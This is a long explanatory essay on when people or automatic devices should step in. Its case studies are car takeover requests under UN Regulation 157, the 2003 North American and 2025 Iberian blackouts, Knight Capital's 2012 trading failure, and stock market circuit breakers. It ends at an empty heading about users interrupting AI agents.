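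Drivers can begin to respond before they understand the situation. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate action, which researchers commonly define as turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Many experiments have given drivers 7 seconds to take over, but the researchers who first tested that interval noted that drivers were still poorly aware of their surroundings. Later studies recommend from 5 to 15 seconds, and one found that older people preferred 45 seconds over 15.

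More warning time does not always help. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm, because they can see nothing wrong yet. They suggest adapting the warning time to the driver and the situation. They also warn against designing for the average driver, since most takeovers are fairly quick but a few are very slow.

Slow takeover times can change even when the average hardly does. Dinparastdjadid (2020), in *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation*, gave drivers 3, 6 or 9 seconds to respond and varied how much a second task occupied their eyes. These conditions affected fast and slow takeovers differently. In the 2019 meta-analysis, conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread. Its averages leave out people who never responded, who matter most for safety.

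Drivers' beliefs about the car may also affect how quickly they respond. Sheng and colleagues gave half of their drivers a favourable account of the system's reliability in tests and the other half a less favourable one. In the fitted model, drivers given the less favourable account spent less time seeing the cues and moving their hands, which the researchers attribute to closer monitoring. As with speed and experience, the researchers had chosen in advance which part of the model would depend on reliability, so the result does not show whether these drivers also needed less evidence before they acted.

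### What the car does if nobody responds

A driver who has fallen asleep cannot take over, however much time the car allows. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) therefore requires cars with automated lane keeping to stop by themselves if the driver does not respond. It applies to systems that drive at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver does not have to steer or watch the road, but must remain available to take over.

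The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must give a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and switch off any entertainment on its own screens. It keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver has not taken over after 4 seconds, the car must step up the warning and include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel. It may begin its fallback, the "minimum risk manoeuvre", no sooner than 10 seconds after the request starts.

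In this manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If the driver did not respond, a car moving at 130 km/h would travel about 360 metres in the 10 seconds after the request and another 160 while braking, so it would stop more than half a kilometre from where the request was made. The driver can still take over while the car is braking.

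Ten seconds is long compared with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the regulation does not guarantee that every hazard will be 10 seconds away. For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can stop before the event if the driver does not respond. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

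If the car or its automation fails severely, the fallback can begin immediately. This follows Bainbridge's advice that failures that unfold within seconds need an automatic response. It is also difficult to engineer, because the car may have to stop itself with equipment that has just partly failed.

Stopping can also be dangerous, especially in a lane of fast traffic. The car must aim for the safest place it can reach, and a system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. The 10-second wait gives the driver a chance to take over so that the car doesn't have to stop. Drivers also have a reason not to rely on the automatic stop, because they cannot use the automation again until they restart the engine.

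The regulation also protects against needless or accidental interventions. A light touch on the wheel must not override the steering, and the car may suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision. The driver can switch the system off with its button only while in control of the steering, for example by holding the wheel. These safeguards make it slightly harder to intervene, which is reasonable while the automation works but could delay the driver if the automation is wrong about the danger.

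Even when nothing has gone wrong, the car must check that the driver is available to take over. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it does not find them, it must warn the driver at once and issue a takeover request within 15 seconds. Leaving the seat for more than a second also triggers a request.

These provisions come from the version in force since January 2023, which the UN has since amended. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), the changes adopted then concern lane changes and the system's status after an engine restart, not the time allowed for a takeover. In June 2026, the UN adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185.

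The sequence starts only if the car detects that the driver needs to take over. Regulation 157 requires the system to check itself continuously and to request a takeover immediately after any failure that prevents it from meeting the rules. But a car that follows the wrong road marking may not detect a fault, in which case it would make no request and the 10 seconds would never begin. A driver using automated lane keeping may also be watching a film, whereas the Leeds drivers were watching the road.

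## Power grid operators in the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

Power grid operators cannot watch every line and generator in a region, so they rely on software that sounds an alarm when one fails, much as a driver relies on a car's takeover request. On 14 August 2003 this software stopped working at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. Two hours later, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, some of them for four days.

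The two governments set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force to investigate the blackout. Its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimated the cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion.

### An afternoon without alarms

When a high-voltage line develops a fault, automatic switches disconnect it, which engineers call a trip. Its power immediately flows through the remaining lines. Customers usually notice nothing, but the grid is less able to withstand the next fault because those lines now carry more. In Ohio, the grid failed gradually as the effects of successive sudden trips added up.

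Three of FirstEnergy's main lines tripped within 36 minutes. All three had touched trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | | Alarms stop |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects itself | A neighbouring company asks about it at 14:32, but operators have seen no sign of it |
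| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line trips | No alarm |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line trips | No alarm |
| 15:36 | | The regional coordinator calls about a possible overload |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton line trips for good | An operator reports at 15:42 that the computers are not updating |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines are tripping | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
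| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star line trips | |

The alarm program had stalled while processing an alarm. The computer that ran it failed at 14:41, and the stalled program moved to a backup computer, which failed at 14:54. Both failures triggered pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the first machine at 15:08. They believed this had solved the problem but did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working. Nothing in the system warned that the alarms themselves had failed.

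The screens could still show mostly correct data, but an operator would have had to search through many displays, some of which took up to 59 seconds to refresh. The operators saw no reason to search because they took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy, when in fact the alarms were not working. When the neighbouring company, American Electric Power (AEP), called again at 15:19 to confirm the earlier trip, FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had received no alarms and saw no problem.

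The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), should have provided a second check. At about 12:15, its software for estimating the state of the grid gave an unreliable result. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to find the cause and fixed the problem, but forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. A second data error then delayed the repair, and the software was not fully working again until 16:04.

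### Calls that nobody put together

That afternoon, FirstEnergy received about a dozen calls that could have revealed the problem. From about 15:35, power plants reported disturbances on their equipment. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called three times in roughly ten minutes, and said on the third call that the plant would not stay connected much longer. A FirstEnergy operator suggested that it must be "somebody else's problem".

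A report that reached the control room at 15:45 misled the operators. Tree trimmers had seen a line hit a tree, but the report named the wrong line. The operator could see power flowing through that line, which added to the confusion.

According to the Task Force, the operators rarely shared such clues with each other. One worked across the hall from the others, and each kept a separate handwritten log. Each operator could therefore have too little evidence to act on, even when their combined evidence would have been enough.

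The downside of acting did affect one decision. When the computer staff learned at 15:42 that the alarms had failed, they discussed a full restart with the operators. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the operators would have had even less information until the restart finished. A full restart early the next morning fixed the alarms.

### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

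Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some customers so that the grid can keep supplying the rest. It reduces the flow through overloaded lines and helps restore voltage. Operators use it as a last resort, after trying measures such as changing which power plants run.

The Task Force used computer models to estimate how much load FirstEnergy would have had to shed around Cleveland and Akron. Cutting 1,000 megawatts (MW) before 15:41 would have reduced the load on the Star–South Canton line from 91% to 81% of its emergency limit. That line might have tripped anyway because a tree stood beneath it, but the models indicated that the cut would have kept the Sammis–Star line from tripping later. As more lines tripped, the necessary cut grew to 1,500 MW.

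The Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 MW of load before the Sammis–Star line tripped at 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. But elsewhere in its report it warned that even a large cut might have been too late by 15:46. The modelled cut would still have left the line at 101% of its limit, so 1,500 MW looks like a minimum.

A 1,500 MW cut would have disconnected 22% of the area's load. The blackout disconnected 61,800 MW, about 41 times as much. If the cut was certain to work and both outages lasted equally long, then by the cost comparison in the first section, shedding load was the better choice once the probability of a blackout exceeded 1,500/61,800, or 2.4%. For an operator who considered only the customers around Cleveland and Akron, the threshold would be 22%. Most of the benefit would have gone to people FirstEnergy did not serve, while only its own customers would have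 lost power in the cut.

FirstEnergy never attempted to shed load. The Task Force's main explanation is that for most of the afternoon the operators did not know they needed to. They had also learned their work on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had not practised for one on a simulator. The company's load-shedding plan dealt mainly with electricity shortages. The company could disconnect only a few groups of customers remotely and had to send staff out to switch off the others.

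Lack of authority was less of an obstacle. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority and the duty to shed load in an emergency. MISO's authority was less clear because FirstEnergy had not signed its agreement, but the Task Force thought MISO should have ordered action anyway.

Cutting power to some customers would have caused a certain and immediate loss even if the cut proved needless, and nobody would have seen the blackout that a successful cut prevented. The Task Force recommended protecting operators who shed load under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation, which suggests it thought fear of blame could deter them. But its account of the afternoon mentions nobody at FirstEnergy who considered shedding load and decided against it. The 2003 blackout is therefore weak evidence that the consequences of acting deterred the operators.

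Neighbouring control rooms tried a less drastic measure. At 15:35, AEP asked its own coordinator, PJM, to cut 350 MW from the electricity trades loading the Star–South Canton line. Such requests were usually for 25 to 50 MW, so staff checked why this one was so large. The line tripped six minutes after AEP's request. The measure normally takes 30 to 60 minutes to work, and the Task Force calculated that it would have made little difference to this overload.

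### When the cascade became too fast for people

The relay protecting the Sammis–Star line divides voltage by current and disconnects the line when the result is low enough to indicate a short circuit. By 16:05:57 the line was carrying so much current at such a low voltage that the relay disconnected it, although the line was only overloaded and had not touched a tree.

The grid then settled for three minutes. Two more main lines in Ohio tripped at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, and at 16:10:36 lines began to trip in rapid succession across Ohio and Michigan. Within about ten seconds, the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. By 16:13, more than 500 generating units had shut down.

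The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop such a cascade once it has started. Automatic load shedding might still have contained the failure for about three minutes after the Sammis–Star line tripped. FirstEnergy had no equipment around Cleveland and Akron to shed load automatically when voltage fell, but modelling suggested that such equipment could have acted by 16:09:06 and reduced or prevented the overloads that spread the blackout.

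When only automatic action is fast enough depends on the equipment as well as the failure. A company that has to send staff to substations reaches that point much earlier than one that can disconnect 1,500 MW from the control room.

Automatic protection also helped spread the blackout. Many relays disconnected lines that were overloaded but had no short circuit. This protected those lines but shifted their power onto others. The Task Force found that the disconnections sped up the cascade and left operators less time to recognise it. In most of New England, by contrast, automatic load shedding helped keep the power on.

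### Rising voltage in Spain

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in less than two minutes. Digital Substation puts the lost load at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessively high voltage.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Too little lowers the voltage and too much raises it. Power plants can supply or absorb it. Lightly loaded lines produce a surplus, which grid operators can absorb by connecting devices called shunt reactors.

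The voltage in Spain began to fluctuate noticeably at about 10:30 but stayed within its permitted range. Then power and voltage started to swing rhythmically. According to *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico*, a presentation of the Spanish government committee's findings, one of these oscillations began at 12:03 and lasted 4 minutes 42 seconds, and another began at 12:19 and lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds.

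The Spanish and French operators responded to the oscillations with measures they had agreed in advance. They connected more lines, reduced the flow from Spain to France and set a direct-current link between the countries to carry constant power (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*). The oscillations died down, but the lines in Spain were now more lightly loaded, so they produced more surplus reactive power and the voltage rose.

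The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The operators' response had helped counter the oscillations but reduced the safety margin against high voltage.

The table shows the main controls that could have held the voltage down.

| Control | How it works | What went wrong |
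|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors | Operators connect them manually | Too little time to connect the rest |
| Transformer settings | Manual, or automatic after a delay | Too slow |
| Conventional power plants | Absorb reactive power automatically | Some absorbed less than required |
| Wind and solar plants | Keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | Did not respond to voltage |

Bialek (2026) explains that self-adjusting transformers are deliberately set to ignore small changes and wait before responding to larger ones, so that they do not operate needlessly. Alarm thresholds involve the same trade-off, and here the transformer settings made the response too slow.

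At 12:32:57, high-voltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada that was feeding 355 MW into the grid. The plants behind it had also been absorbing reactive power, and without them the voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later, plants producing 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and others producing 928 MW disconnected within the next two seconds. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe's grid, and two seconds later their alternating-current connections to France and Morocco opened.

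The loss of synchronism came 22 seconds after the Granada trip. Power Magazine notes that reconnecting the reactors required a decision and processing time, which the operators did not have. Earlier, they had about ten minutes between the last oscillation and the Granada trip. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between the first loss of a main line and the Sammis–Star trip.

A fast automatic response is useful only if it suits the failure. Load shedding might have prevented the 2003 blackout in Ohio. In 2025 it operated automatically in Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse, because it corrects a shortage of generation and the Spanish failure began with high voltage. Disconnecting customers also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and leaves the lines more lightly loaded, and both effects raise the voltage further.

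### How certain the operators could have been

Investigators know which readings came before a disaster, but operators saw those readings among many harmless ones. A fair test of operators' decisions is what a well-informed operator could have concluded at the time.

In Ohio in 2003, an operator would have had no reason to shed load before 15:05. The Task Force calculated that until then the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. FirstEnergy's staff thought it was an ordinary hot day with somewhat low voltages.

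Losing the first line made the grid insecure, but the available evidence did not show that a blackout was likely. A FirstEnergy executive told investigators that the Hanna–Juniper line had had six lasting outages in about two and a half years, and the other two main lines none. At that rate, the chance of the Hanna–Juniper line failing in any given half-hour was less than 1 in 7,000, far below the 2.4% threshold for a cut of 1,500 MW. An operator who knew only the outage record could not have justified so large a cut, although the true risk was higher because the line was carrying extra load on a hot, still afternoon and hung above a tall tree.

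Regardless of such estimates, the industry's rules required the grid to be able to withstand the loss of any single important component, and gave operators 30 minutes to restore this ability after a failure. A well-informed operator would have started to reduce the flow at 15:05, using less drastic measures first. But the second line tripped after 26 minutes, before the time limit ran out.

By 15:32 the case for shedding load was much stronger. Two main lines had failed in half an hour, and the Star–South Canton line, which had already tripped once, was carrying 120% of its normal limit. But AEP could see the overload without knowing that the Hanna–Juniper line had tripped, and FirstEnergy knew about neither. The information that would have justified a cut was spread across separate control rooms, and the operators had less than ten minutes to combine it.

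The objection that criticism of the operators relies on hindsight is weakest for the last 20 minutes. At 15:45, FirstEnergy's supervisor already feared that they were losing the system. At 15:56, PJM warned FirstEnergy that the Sammis–Star line had exceeded its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm this. PJM used a limit of 1,076 megavolt-amperes for the line and FirstEnergy used 1,310, so a flow that PJM considered an emergency could look acceptable to FirstEnergy. By then the operators had good reason to expect serious trouble, but they were not prepared to shed load quickly.

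The Spanish operators had weaker evidence. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on the grid side was 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit of 435. At the main connection points near Badajoz, the last readings before the plants there disconnected were about 430. An operator who waited for the voltage to exceed the limit would have acted only after the collapse had begun. Meyer-Tien points out in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, so there was almost no margin between normal operation and mass disconnection.

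Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, argued that it had assumed in its planning that power plants would absorb the reactive power required of them, and that shunt reactors could not replace this automatic control. It had an interest in this explanation, but ENTSO-E also found that some plants had fallen short. The missing control was a silent failure for the operators, who, according to pv magazine, had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what the plants delivered.

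Bialek nevertheless argues that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. The operators could expect it after reducing the flow through the lines, but they had less reason to expect it to be so fast because they didn't know how little the plants were absorbing. Red Eléctrica described the earlier voltage swings as normal, although it also called trouble with some railway transformers "a prelude" to what followed, a judgement that was much easier to make afterwards.

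Reconnecting the reactors at 12:22 would have been far less disruptive than cutting off customers. It was somewhat risky because the voltage had just been low and another oscillation might have lowered it again. An operator could reasonably have waited a few minutes, but waiting used up most of the time available for manual action.

### Rules after the blackouts

The Task Force made 46 recommendations. The first was to make the industry's voluntary reliability standards compulsory and penalise companies that broke them. The US Congress provided for enforceable standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Task Force also recommended better emergency training, clear definitions of normal, alert and emergency conditions, and wider use of automatic protection. It wanted operators to stop using cuts in electricity trades, the measure AEP had requested, once a line had exceeded its safe operating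 limit.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025) reported in June 2025 that Spain had long required most renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used this ability. The grid operator was already planning to start using it in the last quarter of that year.

ENTSO-E's panel recommended updating automatic emergency plans to deal with rapid changes in voltage, and also addressed the automatic switching of equipment such as shunt reactors. Enlit reports that the panel wanted grid operators to keep enough fast-acting voltage control in reserve and choose alarm settings suited to rapid rises. Unlike an alarm set at a fixed limit, one that responds to the speed of a rise could sound while the voltage is still within its limits.

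Automatic reactors would still need careful settings. A reactor that responded immediately to every swing could have switched on and off repeatedly during the oscillations, while one that waited several minutes would have switched too late to help at 12:33.

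## Knight Capital and the automatic trading halts

Stock exchanges also have to decide how quickly an automatic device should react. The 2012 failure at Knight Capital, a brokerage firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, shows what can happen without one. When the US market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, a program at Knight began sending out a flood of unintended orders. The staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

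The main account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

### One server out of eight

The program was an order router that took in a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent order was filled. It still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders endlessly if anything switched it on.

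In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the marker on incoming orders that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The first signs of the fault were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to a group of Knight's staff, starting at about 8:01 a.m. The messages referred to the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. The firm therefore had almost an hour and a half before the market opened when it could have found the fault without losing money.

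After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares short, meaning it did not own them.

### A repair that spread the fault

Almost as soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. But the account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

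The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. As a result, more parent orders set off the old Power Peg code, now on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a software fault, and it would have been the right one if the new code had been to blame.

Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, whereas a repair works only if the diagnosis is right. The case for disconnecting also gets stronger the faster losses grow. The error was sudden, because the faulty server sent unwanted orders from the moment the market opened, but the losses kept growing while the router ran, by an average of about $10 million a minute. Suppose a needless five-minute stop would have cost Knight $5 million, an invented figure. Five more minutes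 of a real failure would have cost about $50 million, so by the cost comparison in the first section, the staff should have disconnected the router once they thought a failure was more than 9% likely.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and that its technology team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It did not accuse the firm of lacking a working off switch.

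### A limit that stopped nothing

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected. At the average rate that morning, the positions would have passed it in less than a second. The limit was not connected to the router, so passing it had no effect. If Knight had connected it, a limit that low might have caused needless stops on ordinary days, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds. Another part of the firm already used automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies.

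The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have such controls. The controls must automatically block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders that are clearly wrong in price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight had checks at earlier stages, but nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

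Knight already had a reason to look for such gaps. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. After the 2012 failure it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

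Knight's orders also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Exchanges can limit such disturbances by halting trading when prices move too far. Halts could have protected other investors from some of Knight's orders, but many of the 154 stocks moved much less, so price-triggered halts could not have replaced a limit inside the firm.

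### Price bands and circuit breakers

US exchanges use two kinds of automatic halt, and they measure price changes differently. Price bands apply to single stocks and prevent trades too far above or below a reference price, the average price of trades over the last five minutes. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, which runs the bands, gives their width as 5% for large companies' shares above $3 and 10% for most others above $3. Cheaper shares have wider bands. The bands apply from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and those for large companies double in width for the last 25 minutes.

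A stock can keep trading for a short time after its price touches a band. If the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to the lower band, a 15-second "limit state" begins. If buyers take up those offers or the sellers withdraw them in that time, normal trading continues. Otherwise trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The wait gives the market a chance to correct itself before a more disruptive pause. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states but only 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states.

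Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading when the S&P 500 index of large US companies falls far enough below the previous day's close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and several large trading firms, sets out the rules, which date from 2012. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts all trading for 15 minutes, and each threshold can trigger a halt only once a day. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market until the next trading day.

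A price band therefore responds mainly to the rate of change, and a circuit breaker to the total change. For example, a large company's share might trade at $100 in the middle of the day, with trades spread evenly over time. It could fall by 6% in a minute and then steady, or it could fall by 1% every five minutes.

| Fall | 5% price band on the share | Circuit breaker, if the whole index fell this way from the previous close |
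|---|---|---|
| 6% in one minute | Reached after 50 seconds | Not triggered |
| 1% every five minutes | Never reached | 7% halt after about 36 minutes |

In the fast fall, the reference price stays at $100 because it changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. The lower band is $95, and the share price reaches it within the minute. In the slow fall, the reference price follows the share price down. The share price is never more than about 1.5% below the reference, although after half an hour the share has lost almost as much as in the fast fall. If the share kept falling at that rate from the opening to the close, it would lose 54% of its value without reaching the band. A steady fall would have to exceed roughly 1.5% to 2% a minute to reach the band.

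The circuit breaker catches the slow fall because its reference stays fixed all day. Like the cumulative sum, it takes account of changes too small to stand out individually. But the reference resets to each day's close. If the index fell by 6% every day for a week, it would lose 27% without triggering a market-wide halt.

Automatic trading halts need different settings overnight. According to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), several exchanges planned to offer trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., starting on 6 December 2026. Overnight trades through brokerages and banks made up 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026, and analysts expected larger short-term price swings than in the daytime.

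The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) therefore approved wide bands that do not move. The lower band is usually 20% below the closing price or the 7:45 p.m. price, whichever is lower, and the upper band is usually 20% above whichever is higher. Trades beyond the bands are blocked. Reaching a band does not pause trading, but the stock's main exchange can halt trading in it for the rest of the night. If both reference prices were $100, the fast fall in the example would have no effect, and the slow one would reach the lower band after almost two hours. These bands are a first phase and are to be replaced once the exchanges have data on overnight trading.

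### Halts that came too late or too soon

The exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by 22.6% in one day. The early triggers were falls of a fixed number of points. As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage of it, so the triggers became more sensitive. The exchanges raised the first trigger from 250 to 350 points in early 1997, when 350 points was about 5.4% of the index.

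On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell by 350 points, which by then was only 4.54%, and triggered a half-hour trading halt. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the index fell another 200 points and reached the second trigger, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff later noted that the index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and found little evidence that buyers had become too scarce for the market to work. By that standard the halts were unnecessary. The following year the exchanges raised the triggers to falls of 10%, 20% and 30%.

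The new triggers were too high to halt trading during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell by about 9% in 13 minutes, short of the 10% needed for a halt, and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded for as little as one cent. At the exchange that trades contracts on the future value of the S&P 500, a separate device paused trading in them for five seconds because of a rapid 5% fall. The market began to recover at about the same time, which suggests that a very short pause can help in a sudden fall, though one case can't prove it. After the crash, regulators lowered the market-wide triggers and approved the price bands.

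A needless halt can also result from poor data. If a share opens without a trade, its first reference price is the previous day's close, so a normal reaction to overnight news can look like a sudden jump. There were 101 price-band pauses on the mornings of 9 and 12 March 2020, 31 of them within 30 seconds of the share's opening. The MWCB Working Group considered whether old closing prices caused these early pauses, but they could explain at most 16 of the 31, because the other 15 shares had opened with a trade.

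The market-wide trigger depends on good data too. After the market turmoil of 24 August 2015, the company that calculates the S&P 500 began using prices from all exchanges. The Working Group thinks this probably made the index more accurate in March 2020.

### The four halts of March 2020

As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the 7% circuit breaker halted the market four times in ten days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
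|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The last halt was the only one to follow a gradual fall within the day. Prices began to drop at about 10:45 and took more than two hours to reach the trigger. During that time, the price bands paused trading in only one of the 500 or so stocks in the index. This is to be expected from the worked example, since few stocks fell fast enough to get far below their five-minute average.

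The halts were automatic on the stock exchanges but not on the exchange that traded the S&P 500 futures. Its staff joined a conference call before each trigger was reached and stopped trading by hand when they heard that the index had fallen by 7%. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded. They acted much faster than Knight's staff had, but they knew in advance what would trigger the halt and what to do, and did not need to find out why prices were falling.

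The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices quoted by buyers and sellers soon became steadier. This is weak evidence that the halts calmed the market, because three of them came within six minutes of the opening, when prices often swing most, and the swings might have subsided anyway. The report is also inconsistent about how calm the market became. Its analysis mostly compares the later swings with those of the surrounding turbulent weeks, but its conclusion compares them with those of January, which was quieter.

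*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a comparison group to estimate the effects of the halts themselves, and its results are mixed. Just after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market, though any benefit came after a brief period of more difficult trading.

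Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the halts were necessary. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports his view that the market showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as it approached the triggers. The pandemic had changed what companies were worth, and prices were adjusting to the news. A halt then stops people who have good reasons to trade and delays the adjustment. The trigger measures only how far prices have fallen, so it halts trading whether the cause is news, panic or a software fault.

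### Selling before the doors close

Traders, unlike pumps and autopilots, know what price will trigger a halt and can act before the market reaches it. An investor who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with shares during it. If many do so, they push the price towards the trigger and make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker to show how this could happen. Holding shares through a halt is risky because the owner cannot respond to news. As a halt becomes more likely, investors want to hold fewer shares, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. In S&P 500 futures data from 2013 to 2020, price swings, trading volume and the tendency towards sharp falls all increased as the market approached a trigger,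 and the price swings increased at a growing rate. But markets are usually in turmoil when they have fallen that far, so the pattern alone does not show how much of the increase the trigger caused.

In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker with a first threshold of 5%. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. According to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. Chen argues that a threshold should be wider where prices normally move more, and Chinese prices move more than American ones. A 5% fall was therefore weaker evidence of a breakdown in China than in the United States, so the tight threshold caused more needless halts and gave traders more reason to sell before them.

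The exchanges dispute that the magnet effect played a part in March 2020. Research by the WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The Working Group noted that the index fell by 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%. On the four days with halts, it fell further after trading resumed but never reached 13%.

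These replies carry limited weight. The magnet effect makes a halt more likely but not certain, so a day on which the index stopped at 6.07% does not refute it. Trading lasted only one second before the halt on 16 March and about five minutes on two other days, which left little time for any effect to appear. Traders had time to see a halt approaching only on 18 March. The WFE's finding is more relevant because it concerns what traders did, but it too rests on only four halts, and the WFE has an interest in defending its members' rules.

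Older research on daily price limits, which cap how far a price can move in a day, has produced mixed results. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews studies that found a magnet effect in Taiwan and Korea, and a study of US Treasury bond futures that found prices tended to turn back instead. One of the Taiwanese studies found strong evidence that prices sped up towards the upper limit but only weak evidence for the lower one, so fear of being unable to sell cannot be the whole explanation.

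One possible remedy is to change what the trigger measures. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019), a halt triggered by the size of price swings had weaker side effects than one triggered by the price level. Chen similarly wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading, but these signs don't always appear together. Just before the halt on 18 March 2020, quoted prices were swinging more than usual, but for most kinds of stock the number of shares on offer at the best prices was about the same as in January. A trigger based on price swings might have halted the market that afternoon, while one based on a shortage of buyers and sellers probably would not have.

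## Users who interrupt AI agents

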